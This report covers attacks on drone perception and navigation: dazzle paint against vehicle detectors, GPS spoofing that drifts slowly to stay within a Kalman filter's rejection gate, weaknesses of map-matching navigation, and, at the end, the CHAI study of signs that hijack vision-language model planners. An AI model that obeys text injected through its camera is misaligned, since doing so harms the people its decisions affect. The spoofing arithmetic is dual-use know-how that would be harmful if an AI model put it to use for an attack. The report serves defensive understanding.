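Training fits a recognition model to labelled pictures but does little to determine how the model responds to objects unlike those pictured. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that such models learn to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. Forest-green paint and the "Z" that marks many Russian vehicles would be obvious cues. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the striped paint puts the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the model's training images.

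Striped paint can matter even if the model doesn't fail completely. A detector gives each candidate object a confidence score and reports only objects that score above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, paint that lowers a truck's score from 0.9 to 0.6 makes no difference, but lowering it to 0.4 keeps the software from flagging the truck in that frame.

Unlike the printed umbrella, the stripes are not optimised against a model, so the painters don't need access to one. But they can't easily find out whether the stripes work, and an unfamiliar appearance may lower the score, leave it unchanged or even raise it.

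Humphreys and De Cubber explained why the paint might work but did not report a test. In De Cubber's view, the patterns would affect a detector if its training images did not include them. Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a news item from Humphreys's group, goes further and says experts "confirm" that the stripes can confuse such systems, but cites no additional evidence.

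### Human operators and thermal cameras

A person can easily recognise a striped truck, probably from farther away than a green one. Newdick therefore argues that the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. He presumes the aim is to avoid detection during the automatic search, before an attack begins.

How much the paint helps depends on how closely operators watch the video. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes the drones as still under remote operators' control. An operator watching one video feed would probably notice a striped truck even if the software didn't flag it. But RFE/RL reports that one person could oversee several Hornets at once, and that person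 would rely more on the software to point out targets.

The stripes may matter less once the operator has selected the truck. A tracker like the ones in the umbrella experiments takes its template from the live picture, stripes included, so it does not need to recognise the object as a truck. It is unclear whether the Hornet works this way.

Some drones can attack without a pilot. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian interview about drone autonomy, describes a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July that killed three people. Analysis of the wreckage indicated that the drone had chosen its target itself. The interview mentions Ukraine's Bumblebee drones, which can find and hit a target with or without a pilot. When no person checks the video, a recognition error, whether a missed target or a false one, is more likely to decide what the drone hits.

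A second objection is that thermal cameras record heat rather than visible colour. Newdick notes that infrared sensors may have no trouble with the stripes, especially at longer wavelengths. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the paint itself could reduce the truck's heat signature, or that Russia could combine it with thermal camouflage. The stripes' effect would also depend on the quality of the sensors and algorithms.

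Public reports include no hit rates for striped trucks or for the same kinds of truck before the stripes appeared. Newdick says it remains to be seen how well the stripes work, and the Brave1 spokesperson declined to give specifics. Photographs of a few destroyed striped trucks would not settle this, because nobody outside the two armies knows how many others got through.

### Measuring a pattern from the air

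Researchers have measured the effect of printed patterns on aerial detectors, though on ordinary cars and with patterns computed in advance. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the researchers trained a YOLOv3 detector to find cars from above. With full knowledge of the detector, they computed patterns to hide the cars. They printed these on coated paper, placed them on or around three real cars, and filmed from a tenth-floor balcony at 40 metres and a drone at 60 metres. They also filmed the cars without patterns, and calculated

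$$\text{score ratio} = \frac{\text{mean detector score with the pattern}}{\text{mean detector score without it}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no effect. Across different cars, light conditions and placements, the ratio ranged from 0.197 to 0.748, a 25% to 80% reduction in score. The paper's text gives an upper figure of 85%, which its table does not support. For the white car in sunlight, a roof pattern reduced the score by about 71% in the side street but only 25% in the car park, where the team used a different pattern and filmed from higher up.

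Du and colleagues also tested random patterns, but only by adding them digitally to photographs. Random patterns are a useful comparison for the trucks because dazzle paint isn't computed against a model either. In the side-street photographs, a random roof pattern reduced the average score by 29%, compared with 71% for a computed one. The field test had no random patterns, so it can't show how much of the reduction came from computing the pattern and how much from covering part of the car with a large printed sheet.

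*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports a similar digital test, using mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a detector finds and labels objects. The score fell from 56.2 without a pattern to 20.0 with a random roof pattern and 6.0 with a computed one. This lends some support to the idea that an unfamiliar pattern can impair detection even if it is not optimised. The paper's table of physical results repeats the figures from Du and colleagues, so it is not a second field test.

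A newer study found much smaller effects. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, computed roof decals to fool image-recognition models, using only colours that their printer could reproduce. In simulation, they compared each decal with one of the same size that was not computed to fool the models. The detectors rarely missed, and most of their misses also occurred with the uncomputed decal. Models that label every pixel were easier to fool, but the decals' success rate against one of them fell from 69.1% at 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres.

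Adding something to a vehicle can also make it easier to recognise. One of the pixel-labelling models tended to miss much of a simulated box truck's plain body. A grey square on the roof improved the model's outline of the truck in 96% of cases.

| Test | Effect of an uncomputed pattern | Effect of a computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, roof pattern added to side-street photographs | Score down 29% | Score down 71% |
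| Du and colleagues, real cars | Not tested | Score down 25% to 80% |
| Woo and Lee, roof pattern added to photographs | Precision down from 56.2 to 20.0 | Precision down from 56.2 to 6.0 |
| Shrestha and colleagues, four detectors in simulation | 1.1% to 4.9% of vehicles missed | 2.9% to 6.8% of vehicles missed |
| Shrestha and colleagues, printed decals on toy vehicles | Not tested | 0 successes in 21 pairs of photographs |

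The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of 21 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{21}$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$$

A rate above 13.3% is therefore unlikely, but the test does not rule out the 12.1% found in simulation. The photographs came from only seven camera positions, and if each position counts as one trial, the upper limit rises to about 35%.

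A similar test of the striped trucks would film plain and striped trucks of the same model with the drone's own camera, at the heights and distances it flies. Adding a truck in another unfamiliar paint would show whether the stripes themselves mattered. The test would also have to follow each truck over a whole pass, because a drone gets many chances to recognise it. If the drone's software recognises a truck in only 20% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one detection in ten frames is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Real frames are not independent, since the same paint appears in all of them, so the actual chance would probably be lower.

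### Tyres, painted aircraft and decoys

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. In 2023, photographs showed car tyres on the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise it as a plane, but she gave no numbers. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases, which could make a weapon attack bare concrete.

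Other decoys do not exploit a learned component. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the unarmed foam and wooden drones that Russia has mixed into its attacks since 2024. Each carries a lens that makes it look like an armed drone on radar. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million, so a decoy can be worth launching even if the defenders shoot it down.

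Maurin, who took part in the fighting around Pokrovsk and later founded a company that makes decoys, proposes designing them to fool automatic recognition as well. He says he has not observed decoys having this effect. A new kind of decoy might work when the enemy first encounters it, but a system trained on confirmed examples will identify it as a fake.

### The cost of new paint and new training

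Humphreys expects much the same to happen with the stripes. He told RFE/RL that any particular paint scheme would work only briefly, because developers could retrain the model on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles. Russia could then change the pattern, and the developers would have to retrain the model again. Retraining might even make the stripes a liability. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so developers could train a drone to target them specifically.

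Ukraine and its suppliers have to collect pictures of the new pattern, label them, retrain the model, check that it still works on ordinary trucks and install it on the drones. General image collections are unlikely to help much because they contain few striped army trucks. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) warns that models trained on civilian data may perform poorly on military vehicles, even those without unusual paint. How long the whole process takes is not public. Brave1's spokesperson said only that Ukraine is "continuously adapting".

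Repainting a truck takes paint and labour, but no data or computing power. In some photographs, the white paint seems to go straight over the original green. Changing the pattern on one truck is therefore cheap, but Russia has to repaint every truck it wants to protect, whereas one updated model can go onto every compatible drone.

The developers may not need thousands of real photographs. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of military vehicles without camouflage. Its mean average precision fell from 86.6 on plain vehicles to 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to hide them from several types of sensor. They then used an AI image editor to add camouflage to the training pictures. When these edited images made up a quarter of the training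 data, the score on real camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, although the detector had never trained on a real photograph of one. Performance on plain vehicles did not fall.

Simply drawing black bars across the training pictures raised the score to 62.6, so part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles. The method also worked less well for camouflage that the image editor could not draw convincingly. On multi-spectral camouflage, training with the edited images lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9, but adapting the editor with 14 pairs of example images raised it to 76.5.

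Black-and-white stripes are probably easier to draw than multi-spectral camouflage, so developers might be able to prepare for new patterns before they appear. But Stein and colleagues used close-up, ground-level pictures, and the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, not finding them from the air. Even their best overall result recovered less than half of the lost precision.

A model that ignores paint would be harder to fool, but it could be more dangerous to civilians. De Cubber gave the example of a model trained on military buses, which should not generalize to school buses. Colour and markings help to tell the two apart, and some of the roads where Ukrainian drones hunt for trucks also carry civilian traffic.

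## False satellite signals and the move to navigation by camera

Outdoors, most drones find their position from satellite signals rather than camera images. A receiver for GNSS, the family of satellite systems that includes GPS and Galileo, measures how long signals from several satellites take to arrive and computes its position from the delays. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so even a small transmitter can jam them. Jamming usually prevents the receiver from computing a position, while spoofing causes it to compute a false one.

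Civilian satellite signals follow a public format, so any receiver can use them and anyone can build a convincing imitation. Software-defined radios, which generate radio signals in software, have made the necessary equipment much cheaper. In a common attack called carry-off, the attacker broadcasts copies that line up exactly with the genuine signals. The attacker slowly raises the power until the receiver follows the copies, then shifts them to change the position the receiver computes.

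The attacker in this threat model has a transmitter within radio range, knows roughly where the drone is, and wants to crash it or send it somewhere else. They don't need to know the drone's software, but knowing which checks the false signal has to pass would help.

### How the filter combines its sensors

The main check is in the Kalman filter, which combines satellite positions with readings from the gyroscopes and accelerometers. The filter works in two steps. It first predicts the drone's position from its last estimate and the measured acceleration. Along one axis, the prediction is

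$$x^{-} = x + v\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\Delta t^{2}$$

where $x$ and $v$ are the last estimates of position and speed, $a$ is the acceleration and $\Delta t$ is the time since the last step. When a satellite fix $z$ arrives, the filter moves its prediction part of the way towards it:

$$x = x^{-} + K\,(z - x^{-}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the expected squared error of the prediction and $R$ is that of the fix. If the prediction is much more reliable than the fix, $K$ is small and the fix has little influence.

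Before using the fix, the filter checks whether it is plausible. It rejects any fix for which

$$|z - x^{-}| > g\sqrt{P+R}$$

In PX4, $g$ is 5 by default. If the combined expected error is 1.2 metres, the filter rejects fixes more than 6 metres from the prediction.

Suppose a drone with this 6-metre limit is hovering when an attacker takes over its satellite signal. The filter would reject a sudden 50-metre jump in the false position, so the attacker moves it by 1 metre per second instead. If fixes arrive five times a second, each is 0.2 metres beyond the last. With $K$ at 0.1, the gap between prediction and fix grows to 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 metres, at which point each correction cancels the next 0.2-metre shift. The gap stays below 6 metres, so the filter accepts every fix. After a minute, the false position is 60 metres from the true one, and the estimate is less than 2 metres behind the false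 one. An autopilot trying to hold the drone still would fly it nearly 60 metres the other way.

Inertial sensors can detect the jump because no drone could make it. Covering 50 metres in 0.2 seconds from a standstill requires an acceleration of 2,500 metres per second squared, about 250 times gravity. They can't detect steady drift, because an accelerometer gives the same reading at a constant speed as in a hover. Only the start of the drift involves acceleration. If the attacker takes ten seconds to build up to 1 metre per second, the acceleration is 0.1 metres per second squared, and an error of 0.6 degrees in the drone's estimate of its own tilt would cause an acceleration error of about the same size.

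The drone cannot ignore the satellites for long, because an uncorrected acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared produces a position error of ½ × 0.1 × 60² = 180 metres in a minute, three times the error that the attacker caused. Some filters therefore stop rejecting fixes after several seconds and reset to the satellite position, on the assumption that their estimate has drifted. An attacker who jumps the position by 50 metres and keeps it there might still succeed against such a filter.

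### The Texas experiments and the captured RQ-170

In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) at the University of Texas at Austin describe the founding experiment in spoofing drones. They counted a drone as captured when the spoofer could eventually set its estimates of position and speed. They distinguished overt attacks from covert ones, which are designed to get past the checks in both the receiver and the navigation filter. In a field test, they captured a small unmanned helicopter and gained rudimentary control of it, causing navigation errors from which it could not recover.

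In June 2013, students from the same university changed the course of a yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, by gradually overpowering the GPS signals it received. They were on board with their equipment, which made the attack easier than it would have been from another ship or from the ground.

A far more ambitious attack may have taken place in December 2011. Iran announced that its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of an RQ-170, an American stealth surveillance drone, and landed it with little damage. An Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that the unit had jammed the drone's control signals, which made it switch to autopilot, and had then supplied false GPS data that made a landing site in Iran appear to be the drone's base in Afghanistan.

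The US government acknowledged losing the drone but did not confirm this account. A senior official said there was no indication that hostile fire had brought it down. American aeronautical engineers objected that the RQ-170 steers mainly by inertial navigation, not GPS. But an inertial system that takes corrections from GPS can drift with a false signal, as in the example above, so the objection rules out the attack only if the RQ-170's system took no such corrections. How the drone combined inertial navigation and GPS is not public, so the Iranian claim remains disputed.

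None of these attacks depends on a learned component. The Kalman filter is hand-written and processes the position fixes it receives as designed, so the most direct remedies are in the signal and the receiver. Since July 2025, Galileo has offered a free service that cryptographically signs its navigation data, which lets a suitable receiver detect forged data. Signatures don't prevent jamming, and an attacker may still be able to record and rebroadcast genuine signals. Some receivers use an antenna that reduces its sensitivity in the direction of a jammer, but these antennas add weight and cost. A drone that has to fly through heavy jamming needs another way to find its position.

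### Matching the ground to a stored map

One alternative is to compare consecutive camera images and add up the movement between them, a method called visual odometry. It would reveal the false drift in the example, because the ground below the drone would move while the satellite position stayed still. But small errors accumulate over a long flight, as they do with inertial sensors. *Evaluation of Image Matching Methods for Visual Odometry on UAVs* (Spagnolo, Čehovin Zajc and Dobrevski, 2026) compared five ways of matching such images on simulated flights over Ljubljana, Graz and Venice. A neural network called RoMa gave the most accurate paths, but SIFT, a hand-designed method, came second, ahead of three other learned methods. A real system would be less accurate than the test suggests, because the team supplied the true distance travelled between images.

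To find an absolute position, the drone has to match its view to a map. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization*, describe a typical method. Before the flight, the operator cuts a satellite image of the area into equal tiles. A neural network turns each tile into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its content. During the flight, the network does the same for the camera image, and the software looks for the tile with the most similar vector. The similarity of image $U$ and tile $S_i$ is

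$$s_i = \frac{\mathbf{f}_U \cdot \mathbf{f}_{S_i}}{\lVert \mathbf{f}_U \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{f}_{S_i} \rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ stands for a vector. The value is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction.

This retrieval step gives only a rough position. A second network then finds points that appear in both the camera image and the chosen tile, such as the corner of a roof. If the camera points straight down, the drone's position is the spot on the map that matches the centre of the image. If the camera is tilted, the software also needs the height of each point. It calculates a position from a few matched pairs, counts how many other pairs fit that position, and repeats this with different pairs until it finds a position that fits most of the pairs.

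Trained networks locate drones from camera images much more accurately than hand-written methods do. *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization* (Ye, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 18,000 images that seven models of DJI drone took in 15 Chinese cities, at heights of 30 to 300 metres and many camera angles. The best network ranked the correct map tile first 62.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a hand-written method that compares brightness patterns directly. In the matching step, RoMa, a trained method, placed 73.9% of images within 5 metres of the true position, compared with 52.5% for SIFT, a hand-written one.

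### Accuracy and known failures

Accuracy also depends heavily on the map. Ye and colleagues ran their best combination of methods on two kinds of map: a detailed one made from earlier drone flights over the same area, and one that combined Google Earth images with public elevation data. Terlizzi and Fathian (2026) used building outlines instead of pictures in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*.

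| Test | Map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Made by drone, 7 cm per pixel | 74.1% of images within 5 m, 94.2% within 20 m |
| Ye and colleagues | Satellite, 20 cm per pixel | 18.5% within 5 m, 58.5% within 20 m |
| Terlizzi and Fathian | Building outlines over 254 km² | 7 of 7 flights located, errors of 4 to 38 m |
| Terlizzi and Fathian | Building outlines over 452 km² | 5 of 7 flights located, errors of 8 to 41 m |

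Much of the satellite map's disadvantage comes from its elevation data, which has only one height for every 30 metres of ground. If the map shows a 20-metre-high roof as flat ground, a camera looking down at 45 degrees places that roof 20 metres too far away. The satellite images also differed from the drone's in age and appearance.

Terlizzi and Fathian use only the shapes and arrangement of buildings, which avoids problems caused by differences in appearance. A trained network marks the buildings in each camera image, and the software combines them into a map as the drone flies. It then joins neighbouring buildings into triangles and searches a public database for similar groups. Methods that matched appearance failed on every flight when the search area was 254 square kilometres. However, there were only seven flights, and even seven successes are compatible with a true success rate of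 about 65%. The method works only where there are buildings, and the drone has to fly some distance before it has seen enough of them.

Snow, bare trees and flooding make the ground look different from an older picture. At night, there may be little to match. Water, desert and open steppe have few distinct points in any weather. In one example from Ye and colleagues, a wrongly chosen tile put the drone's estimated position 649 metres from its true one. If the camera's result goes into the same Kalman filter as the satellite fixes, the rejection check can catch an error this large, as long as the prediction is still good.

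Computing power is another limit. RoMa took about 0.66 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, long enough for a drone flying at 15 metres a second to travel 10 metres. A faster learned matcher took about 0.1 seconds but placed only 62.9% of images within 5 metres of their true position.

### Russia's Geran drones and Ukraine's road lights

Russia already uses map matching in long-range attack drones. On 5 October 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, described a navigation unit called Susanin in an upgraded version of the jet-powered Geran-4. Militarnyi's *Geran-4 Gets Russian Engine and New Navigation System* (2026) reports that Russia began using this version in the autumn. Susanin compares camera images with pictures stored on board to correct the drone's route.

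NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026) quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, as saying that ordinary images from Google are enough for basic orientation. He says Russia had already used similar technology on smaller drones, including the Lancet. Ordinary jammers don't affect this kind of navigation.

Susanin may not contain a learned component. HUR calls it a "correlation" system, which usually means one that compares brightness patterns directly. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*, likens it to DSMAC, the picture-matching system on American Tomahawk missiles. Direct comparison did very badly in the tests by Ye and colleagues, but a Geran has an easier task because it flies a planned route with a camera pointing down, and its other sensors indicate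 roughly where to look.

Kryzhanivska, who draws partly on Russian Telegram channels, describes how the sensors work together. The satellite receiver, when it works, narrows the area that Susanin has to search. The drone looks for a match at planned checkpoints, and if it doesn't find one, it continues to the next checkpoint on inertial navigation. Planners choose straight lines and sharp contrasts as landmarks in cities, and roads, power lines and riverbeds on plains. Over water or open steppe, they plan corrections only at the edges or not at all. Russian sources claim accuracy within a few metres near the target, but there is no public test of this.

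The system's weaknesses have led to a discussion in Ukraine about street lighting. Mukhina (2026), in *Russian "Susanin" drone component may push Ukraine into nighttime blackouts*, reports Beskrestnov's warning of 28 October that the country may have to rethink its blackouts if Russia uses such drones in large numbers at night, and that lights on roads and highways would be the first concern. In 24 Kanal's *Україна може повернутися до світломаскування* (2026), he explained that the camera picks out contrasting points on the ground by day and can see the lamps along roads by night. Ukraine also dimmed its lights in 2022. VolynPost's *Через нову загрозу з боку Росії Україна може повернутися до світломаскування* (2026) reports Beskrestnov as saying that people did so then "out of fear and misunderstanding" and that this time it would probably have to be deliberate.

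It is unclear how much darkness would help. Kryzhanivska describes Susanin as mainly a daytime system that switches to inertial navigation at night. This doesn't necessarily contradict Beskrestnov, because a lit highway can be easy to recognise even when the fields around it are dark. But the Geran-5 that HUR examined had a dual-band camera. If one of the bands is thermal infrared, the camera might still detect an unlit road, because asphalt and soil cool at different rates. Unlit roads would also cause accidents, whether or not they hindered the drones.

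Russia may soon use more than cameras to navigate its drones. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*, cites an adviser who says Russia is studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field. This would work in darkness and over water.

### What the camera leaves exposed

Makers of camera navigation tend to present it as a complete defence against spoofing. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Use Vermeer Optical Navigation System* describes Vermeer's system, already on 40 to 50 drones, as invulnerable to spoofing because it doesn't depend on GPS. This is true of false radio signals. Camera navigation is also harder to disrupt, since one jammer can affect every satellite receiver for kilometres around, while disrupting map matching requires changing the view along the drone's route.

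But a drone that navigates by camera depends on its map. If an attacker altered the map file so that every tile was labelled 50 metres too far east, the camera images would still match the tiles well, but the drone would always calculate its position as 50 metres too far east. Vermeer's maps use satellite images from outside contractors, so more than one company handles the data before a flight. The usual protection is a digital signature on the file, which reveals changes made after signing but not an error or deliberate falsification by the supplier.

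A false satellite signal can also do harm indirectly, if the drone uses its satellite position to choose which part of the map to search. A spoofer can then make it search the wrong part, where the software may find a plausible match among similar streets or fields. It would be safer to search around the position predicted from inertial sensors and widen the area as that prediction becomes less certain. However, methods based on appearance tend to fail when the search area is larger.

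An attacker can also wait for bad weather. A jammer that has little effect on a camera-guided drone on a clear day may work in fog, when the drone has only its inertial sensors. Camera navigation therefore removes much of the risk from radio attacks in good visibility but little of it in bad weather, and it makes the drone depend on a map.

### Using the camera to detect spoofing

A drone can also keep navigating by satellite and use its camera to check the reported position. *DeepSIM* (Xue, Niu and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system. The drone retrieves a satellite image of the place its GPS receiver reports and uses a neural network to determine whether it shows the same ground as the camera image. This is easier than finding an unknown position, because the drone has to check only one place. The team trained and tested its networks on 967 pairs of images, some from real drones,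 and the best network detected spoofing with a success rate of about 95% in less than a tenth of a second.

A 5% error rate is high for an alarm that runs throughout a flight. If the network wrongly raised the alarm for 5% of genuine positions, a drone checking once a second would have about three false alarms a minute. The drone could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but consecutive images show mostly the same ground, so an unusual field might cause a series of errors.

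Slow drift is difficult for this method too. From a height of 100 metres, a camera with an 80-degree field of view sees a strip of ground 2 × 100 × tan 40° ≈ 168 metres long. After a minute of drift in the earlier example, the error is 60 metres, and the image at the false position still shares about 64% of that strip with the true view. A network that only judges whether two pictures show the same place may accept it. Point-by-point matching does better because it measures the shift. It should reveal a 60-metre error even with a satellite map, on which the best method placed 58.5% of images within 20 metres. An attacker who stopped at 15 metres would be much harder to detect and could still send a delivery to the wrong garden.

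The Ukrainian drone maker Perun says its AI-based navigation detects GPS spoofing and switches over automatically. According to razomua.media's *Drone That Cannot Be Jammed*, the company puts the error at up to 5%. If that means 5% of the distance flown, a drone could be 500 metres off after 10 kilometres.

### Attacks on the matching itself

Learned matchers can also fail under deliberate attack. In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) tried eight attacks on networks that recognise places, four of them designed for this task. In their simulations, even an alarm that warned the robot of only 75% of attacks, with false alarms up to 25% of the time, could cut the average position error along the route by about half. In *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor*, Pao, Lai and Lin (2024) computed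 patches to attack the later step, in which software matches individual points. Some patches prevented correct matches, and others created matches between unrelated parts of two images.

Neither project tested its attack on a drone in flight, where a printed pattern could take up very little of the camera's view. From 100 metres up, for example, a 10-metre square sheet on a roof covers about a third of one per cent of a square view 168 metres across. False matches on the sheet would have to outnumber genuine matches from the surrounding streets, because the software looks for a position that most of the matched pairs support. The attack would be more likely to work over featureless ground, which offers few genuine matches, or at low altitude, where the sheet fills more of the picture.

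An attacker may not need to alter the camera image, because the software relies on the drone's compass heading to turn the image to match the map. When Ye and colleagues added random errors to the heading with a standard deviation of 60 degrees, the share of images placed within 5 metres fell by 25.7 percentage points. Errors of 10 degrees reduced it by only 1.9 points. The experiment tested noisy sensors, not an attack, but it shows that a drone's camera navigation also depends on its compass.

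### The privacy cost of looking down

While a drone that navigates by satellite can leave its camera off until it needs to land, one that navigates by map matching has to photograph the ground regularly throughout the flight, including gardens and balconies. A drone that uses its camera only to detect spoofing has to do the same, because a false signal can begin at any time.

How much the pictures reveal depends mainly on height, though a sharper camera would show more. If the camera has an 80-degree view and 1,080 rows of pixels, each pixel covers about 16 centimetres of ground from 100 metres up, so a person seen from above is only about three pixels wide. From 30 metres, each pixel covers less than 5 centimetres, which is enough to see that someone is sunbathing or that a car has left the drive.

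The drone could match each of these pictures on board, save only the resulting position and delete the picture. The method that Terlizzi and Fathian use could store even less, since it needs only the outlines of buildings once the network has found them. But operators have good reasons to keep images, for example to investigate a crash or to retrain the network on places where it failed. People on the ground can't tell whether a passing drone is keeping its images or deleting them.

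The map can be more intrusive than the flight that uses it. The most accurate results came from a map with 7-centimetre pixels, made by flying over the whole area in advance and photographing it from many angles. Such a map has to be updated as the area changes. Using public satellite images avoids these survey flights, but the share of positions correct to within 5 metres drops from 74.1% to 18.5%.

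## Signs and spoken requests that redirect robots run by language models

A drone that has to land in an emergency must distinguish an empty roof from a crowded one, and engineers can't write rules for every roof in a city. Some researchers therefore let a vision-language model decide, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Such a model can often handle scenes that its developers didn't anticipate. It can also read text in the images, so someone can try to mislead it with a sign in plain words.

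### A written command between camera and controller

The drone photographs the roofs below and sends the picture to the model with a system prompt, the developer's fixed description of the task. The model replies with a short command, such as "left roof", and conventional software flies the drone there. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) used a similar arrangement for a robot arm in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. Their model had to name the item to pick up, the basket to put it in and the steps in between. Vision-language-action models control the robot without first writing out a command or plan.

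Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the model's answer as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

Here $f_v$ turns the image $I$ into lists of numbers, $f_t$ does the same for the prompt $p$, and the language model $f_l$ produces the answer $y$ from both. Both sets of numbers lie in the same space, so a photographed word can carry much the same meaning as a typed one. The model can often detect that the word came from the image, but nothing in this design ensures that it treats the word as part of the scene rather than as an instruction.

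In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input, and the model treats it as an instruction. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker changes the task before it reaches the robot, for example by tampering with the robot's job queue. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the task unchanged and puts the text on a notice, label or wall in view of the robot's camera. Indirect injection requires access to the robot's surroundings but not to its network.

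A sign also exploits a different error from the printed umbrella, which made a tracker misjudge what was in the picture. A model that follows a sign has usually read it correctly but wrongly treats the text as an instruction it should follow.

### How CHAI finds a sign that works

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University developed CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI") to learn which signs work and how to find them automatically. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) calls the project the first academic study of such attacks on robots.

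The attacker in this threat model wants the model to give a particular wrong answer. They can put a sign where the camera will see it, perhaps on a roof they own or on a screen they can later wipe, but they can't touch the machine or break into its software. The attack is black-box, but the attacker can query the same model and knows the task and the system prompt. Burbano and colleagues argue that product documentation often discloses the task and prompt, or that they leak. Knowing the prompt is still a considerable advantage, because it contains the words that the model matches to the scene.

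The attacker doesn't know exactly which picture the drone will take, so one sign has to work in many pictures:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(p,\, g(I_i, \pi)) = y_i^{t} \,\big]$$

Here $I_i$ is one of $n$ pictures, $\pi$ is the sign's wording and appearance, and $g$ pastes the sign into the picture. The bracket equals 1 if the model $f$ gives the attacker's chosen answer $y_i^t$, and 0 otherwise. The objective resembles the averaging over viewing conditions used for printed patterns, but a black-box attacker has no gradient, so the program must try signs and count successes.

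Another language model, GPT-4, first proposes a short phrase, and the program pastes it into the pictures in high-contrast colours and queries the target model. GPT-4 then receives the score and proposes a new phrase. Once the program has ten phrases, it searches over the phrase, the colour of the letters and usually the colour of the background together. With 256 levels each of red, green and blue, varying both colours gives 10 × 256⁶, or about 2.8 quadrillion, possible signs. That is too many to test individually, so the program uses the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of random signs, keeps the best, draws the next batch mostly from similar ones, and repeats. The paper also describes font, size and position as part of the search, but the team varied only the wording and colours to save queries.

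### Results in simulation and on a small car

Burbano and colleagues tested three tasks. In the landing task, a drone chose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker's sign was on the crowded roof. The driving task used DriveLM, a system in which a model answers a series of questions about images from a car's six cameras and then chooses an action. The attacker tried to make it choose an unsafe action, such as moving off while pedestrians were crossing. In the tracking task, a drone system called CloudTrack searched for a particular police car. A detector found the cars in view, and a vision-language model judged which one matched the description. The attacker tried to make the model choose an ordinary car.

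The paper reports success rates of up to 95.5% in tracking, 81.8% in driving and 72.8% in simulated drone landing, and at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle. The 95.5% figure appears only in the introduction, while the detailed tracking results are 92.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL2.5 8B, a small model with downloadable weights. The team ran the full method on only these two models.

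| Task and model | Plain sign | Optimised sign | Optimised sign, new pictures | No sign, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 25.5% | 72.8% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Landing, InternVL | 58.8% | 66.4% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 86.5% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 0% |
| Tracking, InternVL | 84.9% | 92.5% | 66.5% | 15.0% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 66.2% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 2.1% |
| Driving, InternVL | 50.6% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 33.1% |

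The plain signs used phrases from the first stage in simple colours such as black and white. In the driving task, the figures for plain signs cover only attempts to make the car proceed. Optimised signs succeeded in 84.2% of such attempts with GPT-4o and 55.2% with InternVL.

Wording mattered more than colour. When the team optimised the colours but used a phrase from outside the search, success against GPT-4o fell to 6.3% in landing and 0% in tracking. Optimising the colours made a large difference only in landing with GPT-4o, where it nearly tripled the success rate. An attacker with the right words could therefore often skip the rest of the method, although finding those words required querying the target model.

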